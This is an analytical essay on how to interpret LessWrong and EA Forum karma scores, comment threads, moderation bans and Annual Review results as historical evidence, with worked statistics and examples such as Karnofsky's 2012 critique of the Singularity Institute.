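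New accounts can gain voting power by upvoting one another, however. A participant in the 2014 discussion pointed out that if five sockpuppets do this, everything they write immediately gains 4 points. If each account writes five comments, it has 20 karma. The old site allowed four downvotes per point of karma, so the five accounts could then have cast 400 downvotes in total. Today, 20 karma would double the value of each account's strong votes to 2 points. Vote weighting also does nothing to restrain established users, and Eugine_Nier was one.

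Nobody can count the cases that moderators missed. Nobody published a finding until more than a year after the complaint of May 2013, and that investigation began only because a target had asked for it. The EA Forum's moderators keep their detection methods vague so that people can't evade them, which also prevents outsiders from estimating how much goes undetected. One user assumed that the moderators had begun giving warnings privately. If so, the published cases don't include every case they found. When a reader of *Please don't vote brigade* asked how much brigading was going on, nobody in the discussion gave a figure.

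A historian can still estimate how large an undetected campaign would have to be to change a conclusion. None of the EA Forum's published findings involves more than eight accounts. If each account had 100 karma, its strong vote would be worth 3 points, and the eight together could move a score by 24. That is enough to make an ordinary comment look very popular or very unpopular, but it would change the score of a 225-point post by only about a tenth.

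## What comment threads add

Comments show a name and a date and usually include a reason, unlike votes, which are anonymous and unexplained. Historians can therefore use comment threads to answer questions that they can't answer from scores. Counting comments is quicker than reading them, but the total is harder to interpret than it looks.

### Comment counts over time

In 2018 a user charted LessWrong's posts per month and comments per post since the site began. One reader thought the charts showed a steady number of posts and a slow decline in comments per post. The reader suspected people keep posting partly to get attention, and thought comments per post were a more genuine sign of the site's health.

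A member of LessWrong's team replied that the median number of comments per post had risen slightly since the relaunch, while the average had probably stayed about the same. He thought this was mostly because Scott Alexander, whose posts used to draw enormous threads, had moved to his own blog. One popular author can therefore shift the average a good deal even if readers respond to everyone else as before.

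Another user remembered hundreds of comments a day and had written his own program to keep up with them. He found it strange that posts on AI alignment now got so few comments compared with the old posts on decision theory, since far more people must be working on alignment.

Users had been trying to explain the quieter threads for years. In *[Meta] The Decline of Discussion*, the 2014 post that charted falling activity in the Discussion section, commenters suggested several causes:

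- The best-known writers had moved to their own blogs, and many other people to Facebook and Twitter.
- People who had met at workshops in the San Francisco Bay Area now talked in person, on private mailing lists or in shared houses.
- A site that teaches people to achieve their goals loses the ones who succeed, because they have less time to argue online.
- Commenting had come to feel more like defending a position than working something out together.

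The first two explanations matter most for the history of ideas. If they are right, some of the discussion of posts from these years is on other public sites, and some took place in person or on private lists and left no public record. People may have argued at length on Facebook about a 2014 post that has four comments.

### What a total can hide

A long thread can also be a sign that readers disliked a post. In *Experiment*, a proposal for a new voting system, a user reported that LessWrong posts with a score of −1 averaged 20.1 comments, while posts with a score of +1 averaged 9.3. The user concluded that the easiest way to get replies is to write something most readers dislike.

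Because most votes are upvotes, a post that ends at −1 has probably had several votes in each direction, while a post at +1 may have had just one. Some of the difference may therefore be because more people saw the disliked posts. The comparison also covers only two scores, both near zero. "AGI Ruin" has both a very high score and a very long thread, with 708 comments.

A critic asked whether the averages counted all comments or only direct replies, since long side discussions often have little to do with the post. The user answered that side discussions would only add noise unless they were more common under disliked posts. They may well be, because an annoyed reader and a defensive author can argue for days.

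Two posts with 40 comments each can have had very different receptions. Forty people may have left one comment each under the first, while two people may have exchanged 38 of the 40 comments under the second. The number of different commenters, or of direct replies to the post, distinguishes these cases better than the total number of comments.

LessWrong's arguments about its own rules can run extremely long. A 2023 moderation post about a dispute between two users drew 560 comments, totaling about 64,000 words. In an earlier thread of about 35,000 words, Habryka wrote some 40 comments trying to persuade one person to comment differently. When such an argument breaks out under a post on another subject, it raises that post's comment count, although hardly anyone in the argument is discussing the post.

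### One thread read closely

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained in a post why he would not recommend giving money to the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The comment thread is worth reading closely because he numbered his main objections and the people he criticised replied under their own names.

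Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, made three objections to the institute's case:

1. An AI built to maximise even a carefully designed "Friendly" goal would be extremely dangerous. He put the chance of disaster above 90 percent, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the design.
2. The institute had neglected the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". Google Maps is a tool: it works out the best route and displays it, and a person decides whether to follow it. An agent would carry out the plan itself. Karnofsky thought that tools were much safer.
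3. The institute's picture of the future depended on many specific assumptions and was very unlikely to come true.

He also questioned the organisation's competence. Among other things, somebody had stolen $118,803 from it, more than a fifth of a year's budget.

The post scored highly and drew a very long thread, but the comments near the top of the page don't fit what either fact might suggest on its own. From the score, a historian might conclude that LessWrong's readers had turned against an institute that the site's founder had helped to start, and from the thread's length, that there had been a bitter fight.

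The first comment on the page is by Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, who had read a draft. He agreed with most of the criticism of the institute's past management. He listed what it had lacked before September 2011, including a strategic plan, a working donor database and proper bookkeeping, and what it had since done about each. He wrote that the list showed an organisation only now reaching a basic level. But he did not accept the argument about tools, which he put among the objections he considered wrong but the institute had never clearly answered in writing.

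Yudkowsky replied that the improvements could not have happened without more money. Muehlhauser, also at the institute, publicly disagreed, noting that many of the changes had cost very little and that several came straight from a beginner's guide to running a nonprofit. He added that he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that anyone donate when he was an intern in 2011. Yudkowsky then explained that he had known he couldn't run the organisation himself, and that the money had kept it running until it found someone who could.

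Readers drew opposite lessons from this exchange. One, impressed by the candour, said they had just fallen in love with the institute. Another wondered whether people who had ignored the basics of management were also ignoring the basics when they disagreed with mainstream AI researchers.

A commenter said the institute believed that any sufficiently advanced tool is indistinguishable from an agent, and suggested that it try to prove this as a theorem. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't believe this. He thought getting the mathematics right was not much easier for a "tool" than for an "agent", so both would mostly go wrong in the same way, though he didn't completely deny that one might be safer than the other.

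Other people had different reasons for doubting Karnofsky. A systems administrator said he routinely starts with a program that answers a question, comes to trust it, and then lets it act without him. Another commenter pointed out that people might follow a tool's complicated plan without understanding where it led. A third expected that by 2080 any graduate student could build an agent, so a general agreement to build only tools would not hold. None of these objections depends on Yudkowsky's argument, and a net score for the post could not have distinguished them.

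The commenter who proposed the theorem was "blown away" by Karnofsky's post, citing its eloquence, calm tone and consideration for readers. Another agreed with this praise and admired the post's goodwill, but felt unqualified to respond on AI. Both approved of the post without saying they agreed with its argument.

Commenters near the top of the page wrote little about the first and third objections. On the day the post appeared, somebody had opened five threads within nine minutes, one for each part of the critique, so some of that discussion took place there. The thread on tools now has 18 points and the one on the institute's competence has 19, compared with 12 for the first objection and 8 for the third. These numbers are small, but they fit the impression that readers cared most about tools and competence.

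Karnofsky's silence under a comment does not show that he conceded the point, because he had warned in the post that he might not read all the comments. He promised only to consider up to 50,000 words that the institute had officially approved. The institute published its main answers later, outside the May thread, as separate posts. Yudkowsky's reply on tools appeared on 12 June and has 152 points, and Muehlhauser's *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* appeared on 10 July and has 71. Karnofsky responded in the comments on both, and guessed that some of the remaining disagreements came from deep differences in worldview.

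Comments can also correct the date given to an idea. *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* (2023) treats Karnofsky's post as the first to draw the distinction. But Karnofsky had pointed to an older discussion in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay "Dreams of Friendliness", where Denis Bider and Shane Legg seemed to have something similar in mind.

### Who writes and who stays silent

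Readers who agree with a post can just upvote it, but those who object have to write something if they want the author to know why. For example, if 800 of a post's 1,000 readers agree with it and 200 don't, and 1 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second leave a comment, the thread will have 8 supportive comments and 20 critical ones. More than two thirds of the comments will be objections, even though four fifths of the readers agreed.

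Readers can have several reasons for not commenting. One commenter on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* normally avoided comments that only expressed agreement, because the upvote button was there for that, and also felt unqualified to discuss AI, so left that argument to "my betters". Other readers may not comment because they don't care about the subject, and their silence looks the same in the thread.

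Experts may be silent for other reasons. In the 2014 discussion of *[Meta] The Decline of Discussion*, a user observed that many of the most respected people around the Singularity Institute hardly read LessWrong, or posted there without commenting. The user guessed that they would lose status by replying to someone of lower standing. Less prominent people may also keep quiet out of deference. In a much later discussion of AI alignment, a reader complained to one prominent pessimist that most people would take his message to mean they should keep quiet, even if they thought they had a solution.

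The order of display adds another bias. The forums normally show the highest-scoring comments first, so the top comment is the one voters liked best, and it may also have influenced later comments and votes. The top comment under Karnofsky's post came from the head of the organisation he was criticising, who was far from a typical reader.

Some people don't comment on a post because they aren't allowed to. LessWrong authors with enough user karma can delete comments on their own posts and ban particular users from commenting there. One author deleted a question he called reasonable, explaining that he didn't want to engage with the person who asked it. These powers can remove a lot from a discussion. The post "Basics of Rationalist Discourse" proposed standards for discussion on the site, and a critic calculated that the users its author had banned from commenting had a combined karma about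 three times his own.

Since 2023, LessWrong has also automatically limited how often people can comment if readers have voted down their recent contributions. A user with an unpopular view may get five replies and be able to answer only one that day. The other four then look like objections the user had no answer to.

### The ban on Said Achmiz

The most disputed ban is that of Said Achmiz, a prolific critic who also helped build GreaterWrong. Habryka announced the three-year ban in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* (2025), after efforts to change how Achmiz commented that, by his account, took around a hundred hours almost every year.

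Achmiz often asked authors for a definition or an example, and held that readers should consider an author who didn't answer ignorant. Habryka estimated that adequately answering a critical comment takes about five times as long as writing one. In his account, authors would write a long answer, Achmiz would dismiss it, and after several rounds they would give up and perhaps never post again. If so, the archive from these years has more of Achmiz's objections and fewer posts by people they exhausted than it otherwise would.

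Most of the evidence for missing posts is private. A moderator recalled in 2023 that seven users with at least 2,000 karma had complained, and that one of them named Achmiz as the reason for leaving. In reply to the announcement, Achmiz wrote that whenever anyone had checked a claim that he was driving away a top author, it had turned out to be false or exaggerated. Habryka then found a comment in which Duncan Sabien, a well-known author, told Achmiz that he had published an essay elsewhere specifically to keep Achmiz out of the discussion. Achmiz accepted that as one example. He also proposed that anyone could use the public record to find every comment in which he asked for examples and count how often the author readily supplied some. He argued that if authors rarely could, his questions had exposed real gaps.

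Zack Davis, another long-standing user, defended Achmiz at length in *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"* (2026). Davis argued that a forum can only force people to improve their arguments if commenters are free to point out any flaw. He noted that none of the complaints Habryka quoted was that the critics were mistaken. He also described a long email exchange in which Achmiz kept finding one of Davis's analogies confusing. Davis eventually cut it, and thought this made the post clearer. He thought it was enough to let each author ban Achmiz from their own posts. Vaniver replied in defense of the moderators, writing that they had kept the site's founding values but ranked them somewhat differently.

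Both sides agree that one commenter, Achmiz, affected what other people wrote, but they disagree about whether this helped or harmed the site. When the moderators limited him to three comments per post per week for three months in 2023, one of them described most of his comments as reasonable and good, and objected mainly to the long arguments that followed them.

Comment threads from before and after the ban are not directly comparable. If nobody asks the author of a 2026 post for an example, that is weaker evidence that the post was clear than it would have been in 2019, when Achmiz might have asked. A rise in friendly comments after the ban would also be hard to interpret, because a site-wide ban removes a person's votes too, and other people may have left with him. One user called the decision a critical step backwards and wrote that this would be their last disagreement with the moderators.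 Nobody seems to have measured whether the site regained more authors than it lost critics because of the ban.

### Votes deep in a thread

Habryka also wrote in his announcement that fewer people vote at each deeper level of a thread. About three levels down, nearly all the votes in Achmiz's disputes came from moderators and a few very active users with a strong interest in him. Achmiz's replies went up and the author's went down unless the moderators voted, in which case scores swung widely in both directions. Authors then mistook these scores for the opinion of the whole site.

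He was describing an impression, since he doesn't look at who votes, and he admitted that he wasn't sure of it. The arithmetic shows that it could easily happen. An author with 1,000 karma writes a reply that starts at 2 points, and only two other people vote on it, each with a strong vote worth 9:

| The two other voters | Score |
|---|---|
| Both upvote | 20 |
| One upvotes, one downvotes | 2 |
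| Both downvote | −16 |

Readers would probably conclude from the first version that the author had won the argument, and from the last that he had lost it badly. The best protection against this mistake is to check the number of votes displayed, which is three in every case.

### Quoting a comment as typical

It is always safe to write that one commenter held a view. Calling the view typical or untypical requires more checking:

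- **Count people.** Several users who independently make the same point in direct replies to the post are better evidence of a common view than one user who makes it ten times.
- **Give the writer's position.** Muehlhauser's comment is excellent evidence of what the Singularity Institute conceded in May 2012, and very poor evidence of what the average reader thought.
- **Report the number of votes with the score, and how deep in the thread the comment is.** A direct reply with 40 votes and a sixth-level reply with three are not comparable, even if both have 20 points.
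- **Use agreement votes if there are any.** They are most useful if the comment makes only one claim.
- **Don't call a comment untypical just because it has a low score.** Look for replies that dispute its content, since readers may have disliked its tone.
- **Check whether the post has changed.** Barnett added a note to the top of *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), stressing that he was not accusing the Machine Intelligence Research Institute of having thought that AIs wouldn't understand human values. A comment attacking that claim is no evidence that its writer rejected his actual argument.
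- **Before writing that nobody objected, look outside the thread.** GreaterWrong lists later posts and comments that link to a post, which is how a reader of Karnofsky's critique can find Yudkowsky's answer. LessWrong's moderation page shows many of the bans and deletions that may have kept an objection out.

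## How scores compare with later judgments

Scores and comment threads mostly record first reactions, though some votes come later. LessWrong and the EA Forum have asked users to vote again on old posts, so historians can compare a post's score with what people thought of it a year or more later.

### How the Annual Review works

LessWrong holds its Annual Review every winter. The first began in late 2019 and covered the posts of 2018. In its summary of the process, LessWrong compares it to peer review and explains that flaws take time to surface and initial excitement takes time to fade. *The LessWrong 2022 Review* contrasts the process with everyday life on the site, where people follow fads and chase karma.

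The Review has three stages:

1. For two weeks, users nominate posts by casting preliminary votes. A post needs two positive votes to continue.
2. For about a month, users write reviews, which are comments that evaluate a post. A post needs at least one review to continue.
3. For two weeks, users vote on the remaining posts.

Most posts drop out long before the final vote. These are the figures for 2024:

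| Stage | Posts | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Published in 2024 | 4,826 | |
| Nominated | 671 | 14% |
| At least one review and a positive vote total | 196 | 29% |
| Selected for the "Best of LessWrong" | 50 | 26% |

About one post in 97 made it to the end. In all, 363 people voted and 94 wrote reviews.

Voters in the Review apply a different standard from the one for ordinary upvotes. *Are we full of bullshit?*, which opened the 2024 Review, asks voters to support posts that made an important intellectual contribution, not just ones they want to see more of.

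Each voter in the Review also has a budget of 500 points, and a vote of strength n uses n(n + 1)/2 of them. A vote of 1, for a good post, uses 1 point, a vote of 4, for an important one, uses 10, and a vote of 9, for an extremely important one, uses 45. The budget covers eleven votes of 9 or fifty votes of 4, but not both. Negative votes use as many points as positive ones. In the first Review, one voter spent 465 points on a single vote of −30 against the post "Realism about Rationality".

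Established users have extra influence in Review votes too. Until the 2022 Review, votes from people with at least 1,000 user karma counted three times as much as other people's. *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* describes the finer scale that replaced this, which multiplies each Review vote by the voter's strong-vote weight. A vote of 9 from someone with 10,000 user karma now adds 81 points to a post's total, compared with 9 points for the same vote from a newcomer.

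The results pages show the size and direction of each vote on a post as a dot, so readers can see disagreement that isn't visible in an ordinary score. In the 2018 Review, every post had at least five positive votes, and all but one had at least one negative vote.

### The 2018 Review

Only users with at least 1,000 karma could vote in the first Review. Of the 430 who qualified, 59 did, and they judged 75 posts. A reader later compared the vote totals with the posts' scores and found a correlation of 0.355. The scores therefore account for about 13 percent of the variation in Review totals, which is the square of the correlation.

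Leaving out one post, "Affordance Widths", raises the correlation to 0.425. The post finished on −140, apparently because voters didn't want its author in a book of the site's best writing. A member of LessWrong's team thought its ideas were basically true and doubted that voters would have given it −140 if they hadn't known who wrote it. He worried that people had also ranked posts in less obvious cases by prestige as well as by truth or usefulness.

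The Review totals were also noisy. The median post had 17 voters, and two or three people with moderately strong opinions could move a post about ten places. Noise lowers a correlation even if the underlying opinions agree closely:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of scores × reliability of Review totals)

Reliability means how closely a second vote by similar people would reproduce the first. If reliability were 0.8 for scores and 0.6 for Review totals, an observed correlation of 0.425 would imply a true correlation of 0.425 / √0.48, or about 0.61. Nobody has measured either reliability, so this only shows how much unreliable votes could lower the observed correlation.

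Scores seemed less closely related to Review totals for posts with more than about 150 points. One commenter saw this as weak evidence of herding. A member of the team pointed out that every vote had counted at the voter's full weight until June 2018, which might have inflated the scores of very popular posts. The results of a later Review suggest a simpler explanation.

### The 2022 and 2023 Reviews

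For the posts of 2023, LessWrong's list of the fifty highest scores, together with the lists for places 101 to 150 and 201 to 250, can be matched with the Review's final ranking:

| Place by score | In the final ranking | In the Review's top fifty |
|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 36 of 50 | 26 of 50 |
| 101–150 | 18 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| 201–250 | 12 of 50 | 1 of 50 |

The rank correlation across the 66 posts in the final ranking is 0.63. It uses only the order of the posts, so one extreme result, like that of "Affordance Widths", can't dominate it.

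Among the 36 posts from the first row, the correlation drops to 0.34. All of these posts scored highly, so the differences between their scores are small compared with everything else that affects a Review vote. Height and basketball ability would likewise be less correlated among professional players than in the general population. The weaker relation above 150 points in 2018 could therefore arise without herding.

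Some posts did very differently in the two votes. "AI Control", about getting useful work out of AI systems that may be trying to subvert their overseers' safety measures, won the 2023 Review but isn't among the year's fifty highest-scoring posts. "SolidGoldMagikarp", about odd words that make language models misbehave, had the highest score but came 19th in the Review. "The Waluigi Effect", about why a chatbot trained to behave well might flip to the opposite, had the second-highest score, with 643 points, but didn't reach the final vote because nobody reviewed it.

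The correlation of 0.63 may be somewhat too high, because the scores at the top of the list date from June 2026, more than a year after the vote. LessWrong displays the winners prominently, with specially made artwork, which probably brings them more upvotes. For example, "AGI Ruin" won the 2022 Review in February 2024, and its score in GreaterWrong's copy from April 2025 was 59 points higher than it had been shortly before the final vote.

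In December 2023, before the review vote, LessWrong published a list of the most-linked posts of 2022 with their scores. For the 38 posts that also appear in *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, the rank correlation between these scores and the review results is about 0.70. Karma votes cast later can't explain this correlation. But nearly all 38 posts are about AI and all are heavily linked, so it may not hold for other posts.

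Voters in the 2022 Review ranked Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin" first, another post by Yudkowsky second and Christiano's reply to "AGI Ruin" third. They thus considered both sides of the argument important, as the karma scores had already suggested, but they weren't asked which side they believed. "What an actually pessimistic containment strategy looks like", which had the third-highest score of the year, came 29th.

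### The EA Forum's Decade Review

The EA Forum ran a similar exercise in the winter of 2021–22, covering posts from 2011 to 2020. Users nominated nearly 600 posts and could then give each one a vote from −9 to 9. In the discussion of *Forum review the best of EA 2011 2020*, the organisers said they had decided not to nominate past winners of the Forum's own prize automatically, because a winner that no user thought to nominate probably hadn't been especially influential.

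About six months later, in *Karma Police* (also titled *Improving Karma*), Nathan Young compared the results with the Forum's scores. He took the first 150 posts in the Decade Review and looked for them among the first 371 in the Forum's inflation-adjusted list. He found the correlation of 0.47 mentioned earlier and considered it a passing grade.

More than half of the 150 posts weren't in the list of 371, and Young gave all of these a rank of 1000. He explained the choice openly and invited better methods, but it has a large effect on the result. In this invented example, the last two of six posts are missing from the list of scores:

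| Place in the review | Place by score |
|---|---|
| 1st | 100th |
| 2nd | 20th |
| 3rd | 300th |
| 4th | 50th |
| 5th | Missing |
| 6th | Missing |

The correlation is 0.82 if the missing posts are ranked 1000th and 0.71 if they are ranked 372nd, the highest rank they could have had. Among the four posts with known ranks, it is only 0.13. Most of the 0.82 therefore comes from which posts are missing, and the same may be true of Young's 0.47.

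Young's comparison also starts from posts that did well in the Decade Review, so it can show how many of them had modest scores, but not how many high-scoring posts did poorly in the review. He doubted that the review had identified the most valuable writing in effective altruism, because influential books such as *The Precipice* were absent from the results.

### Scores and estimated research value

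Scores can also be compared with one person's estimate of what a post contributed. Nuño Sempere, a researcher in effective altruism, estimated the value of early winners of the EA Forum Prize in "quality-adjusted research papers". On this scale, a fairly valuable paper is worth about 0.1 and a particularly valuable one about 1.

Grilo (2022), in *What is the relationship between impact and EA Forum karma?*, compared these estimates with the scores of eight posts. The correlation was 0.43, with a p-value of 0.28, so if the estimates and scores were unrelated, a sample of eight posts would produce a correlation at least this far from zero more than a quarter of the time. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.39 to 0.87, so the data are compatible with anything from a moderate negative correlation to a strong positive one. Using the logarithm, square root or square of the score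 changed the correlation very little.

Grilo also used the best-fitting line to predict the score of a post from its value, and called the results quite poor. The predicted score of a good blog post was only about a third of a point higher than that of a thoughtful comment, though the post was supposedly worth ten times as much.

One reader objected to using a single standard. If only a few people on the Forum care about invertebrate suffering, posts about it will score below average, even though those few people will find them the most valuable. Grilo thought it was good for less pressing causes to get lower scores, because the more pressing ones would then get more attention. That defence assumes voters know which causes are more pressing, so scores can't be used to test whether they do.

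### The chances of a post with 100 points

When a post reaches 100 points, LessWrong automatically opens a market for it on Manifold, a prediction site that uses play money. People can bet there on whether the post will make the Review's top fifty. Every market starts at 14 percent.

A user who checked this figure found 364 posts from 2024 with at least 100 points. If all fifty winners come from this group, a post in it has an average chance of winning of 50 / 364, or 13.7 percent. But users can also nominate posts with lower scores. If five winners had fewer than 100 points, the average would be 45 / 364, or 12.4 percent.

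The average also combines posts with very different chances. In 2023, the chance was 52 percent for the fifty highest-scoring posts, 4 percent for those ranked 101 to 150 and 2 percent for those ranked 201 to 250. A post that reaches 100 points and gains no more probably has much less than a 14 percent chance.

The same user's hobby is betting against popular posts that seem unlikely to win, such as fundraisers, obituaries, April Fools' jokes and announcements. People upvote an obituary to express condolences but have little reason to reread it a year later. The user also bet against a post reporting the results of a community survey they had run, because posts about the community rarely win.

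The three highest-scoring posts of 2024 on LessWrong's list were a fundraiser for the site (612 points), a music album released on April Fools' Day (590) and a collection of OpenAI emails (548). LessWrong selected none of them, although it selected at least 19 of that year's fifty highest-scoring posts. In 2023, posts about the launch of a grants programme, the opening of a conference venue for bookings and Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI each had around 200 points, and none reached the final ranking.

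One exception is the "Statement on AI Extinction", a brief public warning signed by the heads of AI companies and many researchers. It was an announcement, but it came fifth in the 2023 Review, and people still had reason to refer to it long afterwards.

### Popular posts that readers later rejected

In the discussion of *Are we full of bullshit?*, a user proposed an "anti-review" to find posts that had been widely loved but turned out to be false or hopelessly confused. Another user thought the existing Review already did this, since anybody could compare the highest-scoring posts with the Review's results. But in 2024 this comparison would have put the fundraiser first, and there is no sign that its supporters regretted their votes.

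A third user pointed out that the rules discourage criticism. A critic who writes a post's first review makes it eligible for the final vote, which the critic may not want. The user suggested that critical reviews shouldn't count towards eligibility. Under these rules, a post may be missing from the final ranking because critics chose not to review it, because everyone had forgotten it, or because its admirers were too busy in December to review it.

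Even the leading posts don't always get much scrutiny. *Deeper reviews for the top 15 of the 2024 review* extended the discussion period partly because the posts likely to win needed more thorough reviews, especially critical ones. A post can therefore win because many people remember it fondly, even if nobody has checked its argument. LessWrong now shows a line from well-received reviews beside the winning posts, so later readers can see some of the objections.

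### Links and "most valuable" marks

Links from later posts are another measure of lasting regard, and they don't depend on anyone voting. "AGI Ruin" had more of these links than any other post of 2022.

A later author who links to a post found it worth mentioning but may not have agreed with it. The 2022 Review's final ranking includes at least three responses to "AGI Ruin": Christiano's reply, another from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and a collection of opinions from DeepMind's alignment team. Posts also get more links when they cover subjects that people write about often. An essay that persuades a thousand readers to take first-aid courses may get hardly any links, because none of them writes a post about it.

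At the end of 2023, the EA Forum gave each user a summary of their year's reading and let them mark posts as "most valuable". Two posts tied for first place with 28 marks each. One defended the central ideas of effective altruism, and the other argued that Open Philanthropy should spend more on animal welfare.

The staff also published a list of posts that seemed underrated by score. They divided each post's number of marks by its score raised to the power of 1.5, and left out posts with fewer than three marks. A post with 6 marks and 100 points gets 6 / 1,000 = 0.006, and a post with 28 marks and 400 points gets 28 / 8,000 = 0.0035, so the first counts as more underrated. The staff had chosen the power by trial and error the year before. Dividing by the plain score had barely changed the order, and dividing by its square had filled the list with low-scoring posts that only one person had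 marked.

The list included people on both sides of the argument about AI risk. "The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin", by Rob Bensinger, came first with only 3 marks, and Nora Belrose's "AI Pause Will Likely Backfire" came fifth with 6. Bensinger's post had 189 points on LessWrong but didn't reach the final ranking there, so the two forums' later judgments don't always agree either.

The marks aren't independent of the scores. Each user's summary put the posts they had upvoted at the top, ordered by score, so people who stopped partway down the page saw mostly popular posts. Both joint winners still appear on the underrated list because they received more marks than even their high scores could account for.

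### Why the two judgments might agree

In most of these comparisons, the later judgments aren't independent of the scores, because people mainly review posts they have read, and high-scoring posts get more readers. An excellent post that attracted only thirty readers will probably have a low score and no nominations, so both the score and the Review will underrate it. The correlation of 0.355 for the 2018 Review covers only the 75 posts that reached the vote, out of about 1,500 that were eligible.

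The two sets of voters also overlap, though nobody seems to have published by how much. If someone upvoted a post in 2018 and voted for it again in 2020, the second vote isn't independent confirmation that the post was good. LessWrong's staff could separate Review votes by whether the voter had already voted on the post. If scores matched the repeat voters' Review votes more closely than the other voters', that would suggest that part of the correlation came from people repeating their earlier votes.

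The results can change considerably depending on who votes. When the team counted only the 2018 ballots of Alignment Forum participants, a technical post called "Are Minimal Circuits Daemon-Free?" moved into the top ten. It had ranked low in the general vote partly because few voters worked on such questions.

Disagreement between a score and a later vote is just as hard to interpret. The bet offer of April 2022 was popular, but it isn't among the 161 posts that finished the 2022 Review with a positive total. By the time of the final vote, Barnett had conceded the bet. Readers may have upvoted the post because they liked seeing people bet on their beliefs, and they may still like that, so the result doesn't show that they were wrong to upvote it. The post may also have missed the list only because nobody reviewed it. Its absence is therefore very weak evidence of what readers thought in April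 2022.

News posts show the problem even more clearly. A prompt report of Altman's dismissal was very useful to readers in November 2023 but of little use a year later, so its score and its failure in the Review can both be accurate.

### One post and a hundred posts

A moderate correlation is poor evidence about a single post and good evidence about a large group. Suppose that scores and Review results both follow a bell curve, with the correlation of 0.425 from the 2018 Review. Compare a post whose score is one standard deviation above average with a post whose score is exactly average:

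- On average, the first post does better in the Review by 0.425 standard deviations.
- Each post's result also varies for reasons unrelated to its score, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.425²) = 0.905.
- The difference between the two results therefore has a standard deviation of 0.905 × √2 = 1.28.

The expected lead is only a third of the typical variation, so the first post has about a 63 percent chance of doing better, compared with 50 percent for a coin flip.

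With a hundred posts of each kind, the higher-scoring group's expected lead is still 0.425, but the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of only 0.128, because most of the variation between individual posts cancels out. The higher-scoring group has a more than 99.9 percent chance of doing better on average.

A historian can therefore write that the posts LessWrong readers upvoted most in a given year were, on the whole, the ones users still valued later. To say the same of a particular post, the historian needs its Review result, the written reviews or later posts that used it, because a score such as 300 points isn't enough evidence.

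Using a large group of posts doesn't remove errors that all the posts share. If half of the hundred high-scoring posts are announcements, the group will do worse in the Review than its scores suggest. The calculation works best for posts of the same kind, such as a hundred essays on AI strategy from the same year.

In the 2023 results, 26 of the 50 highest-scoring posts were winners, compared with 2 of the 50 in places 101 to 150. Posts in the top group were much more likely to win, but nearly half of them didn't.
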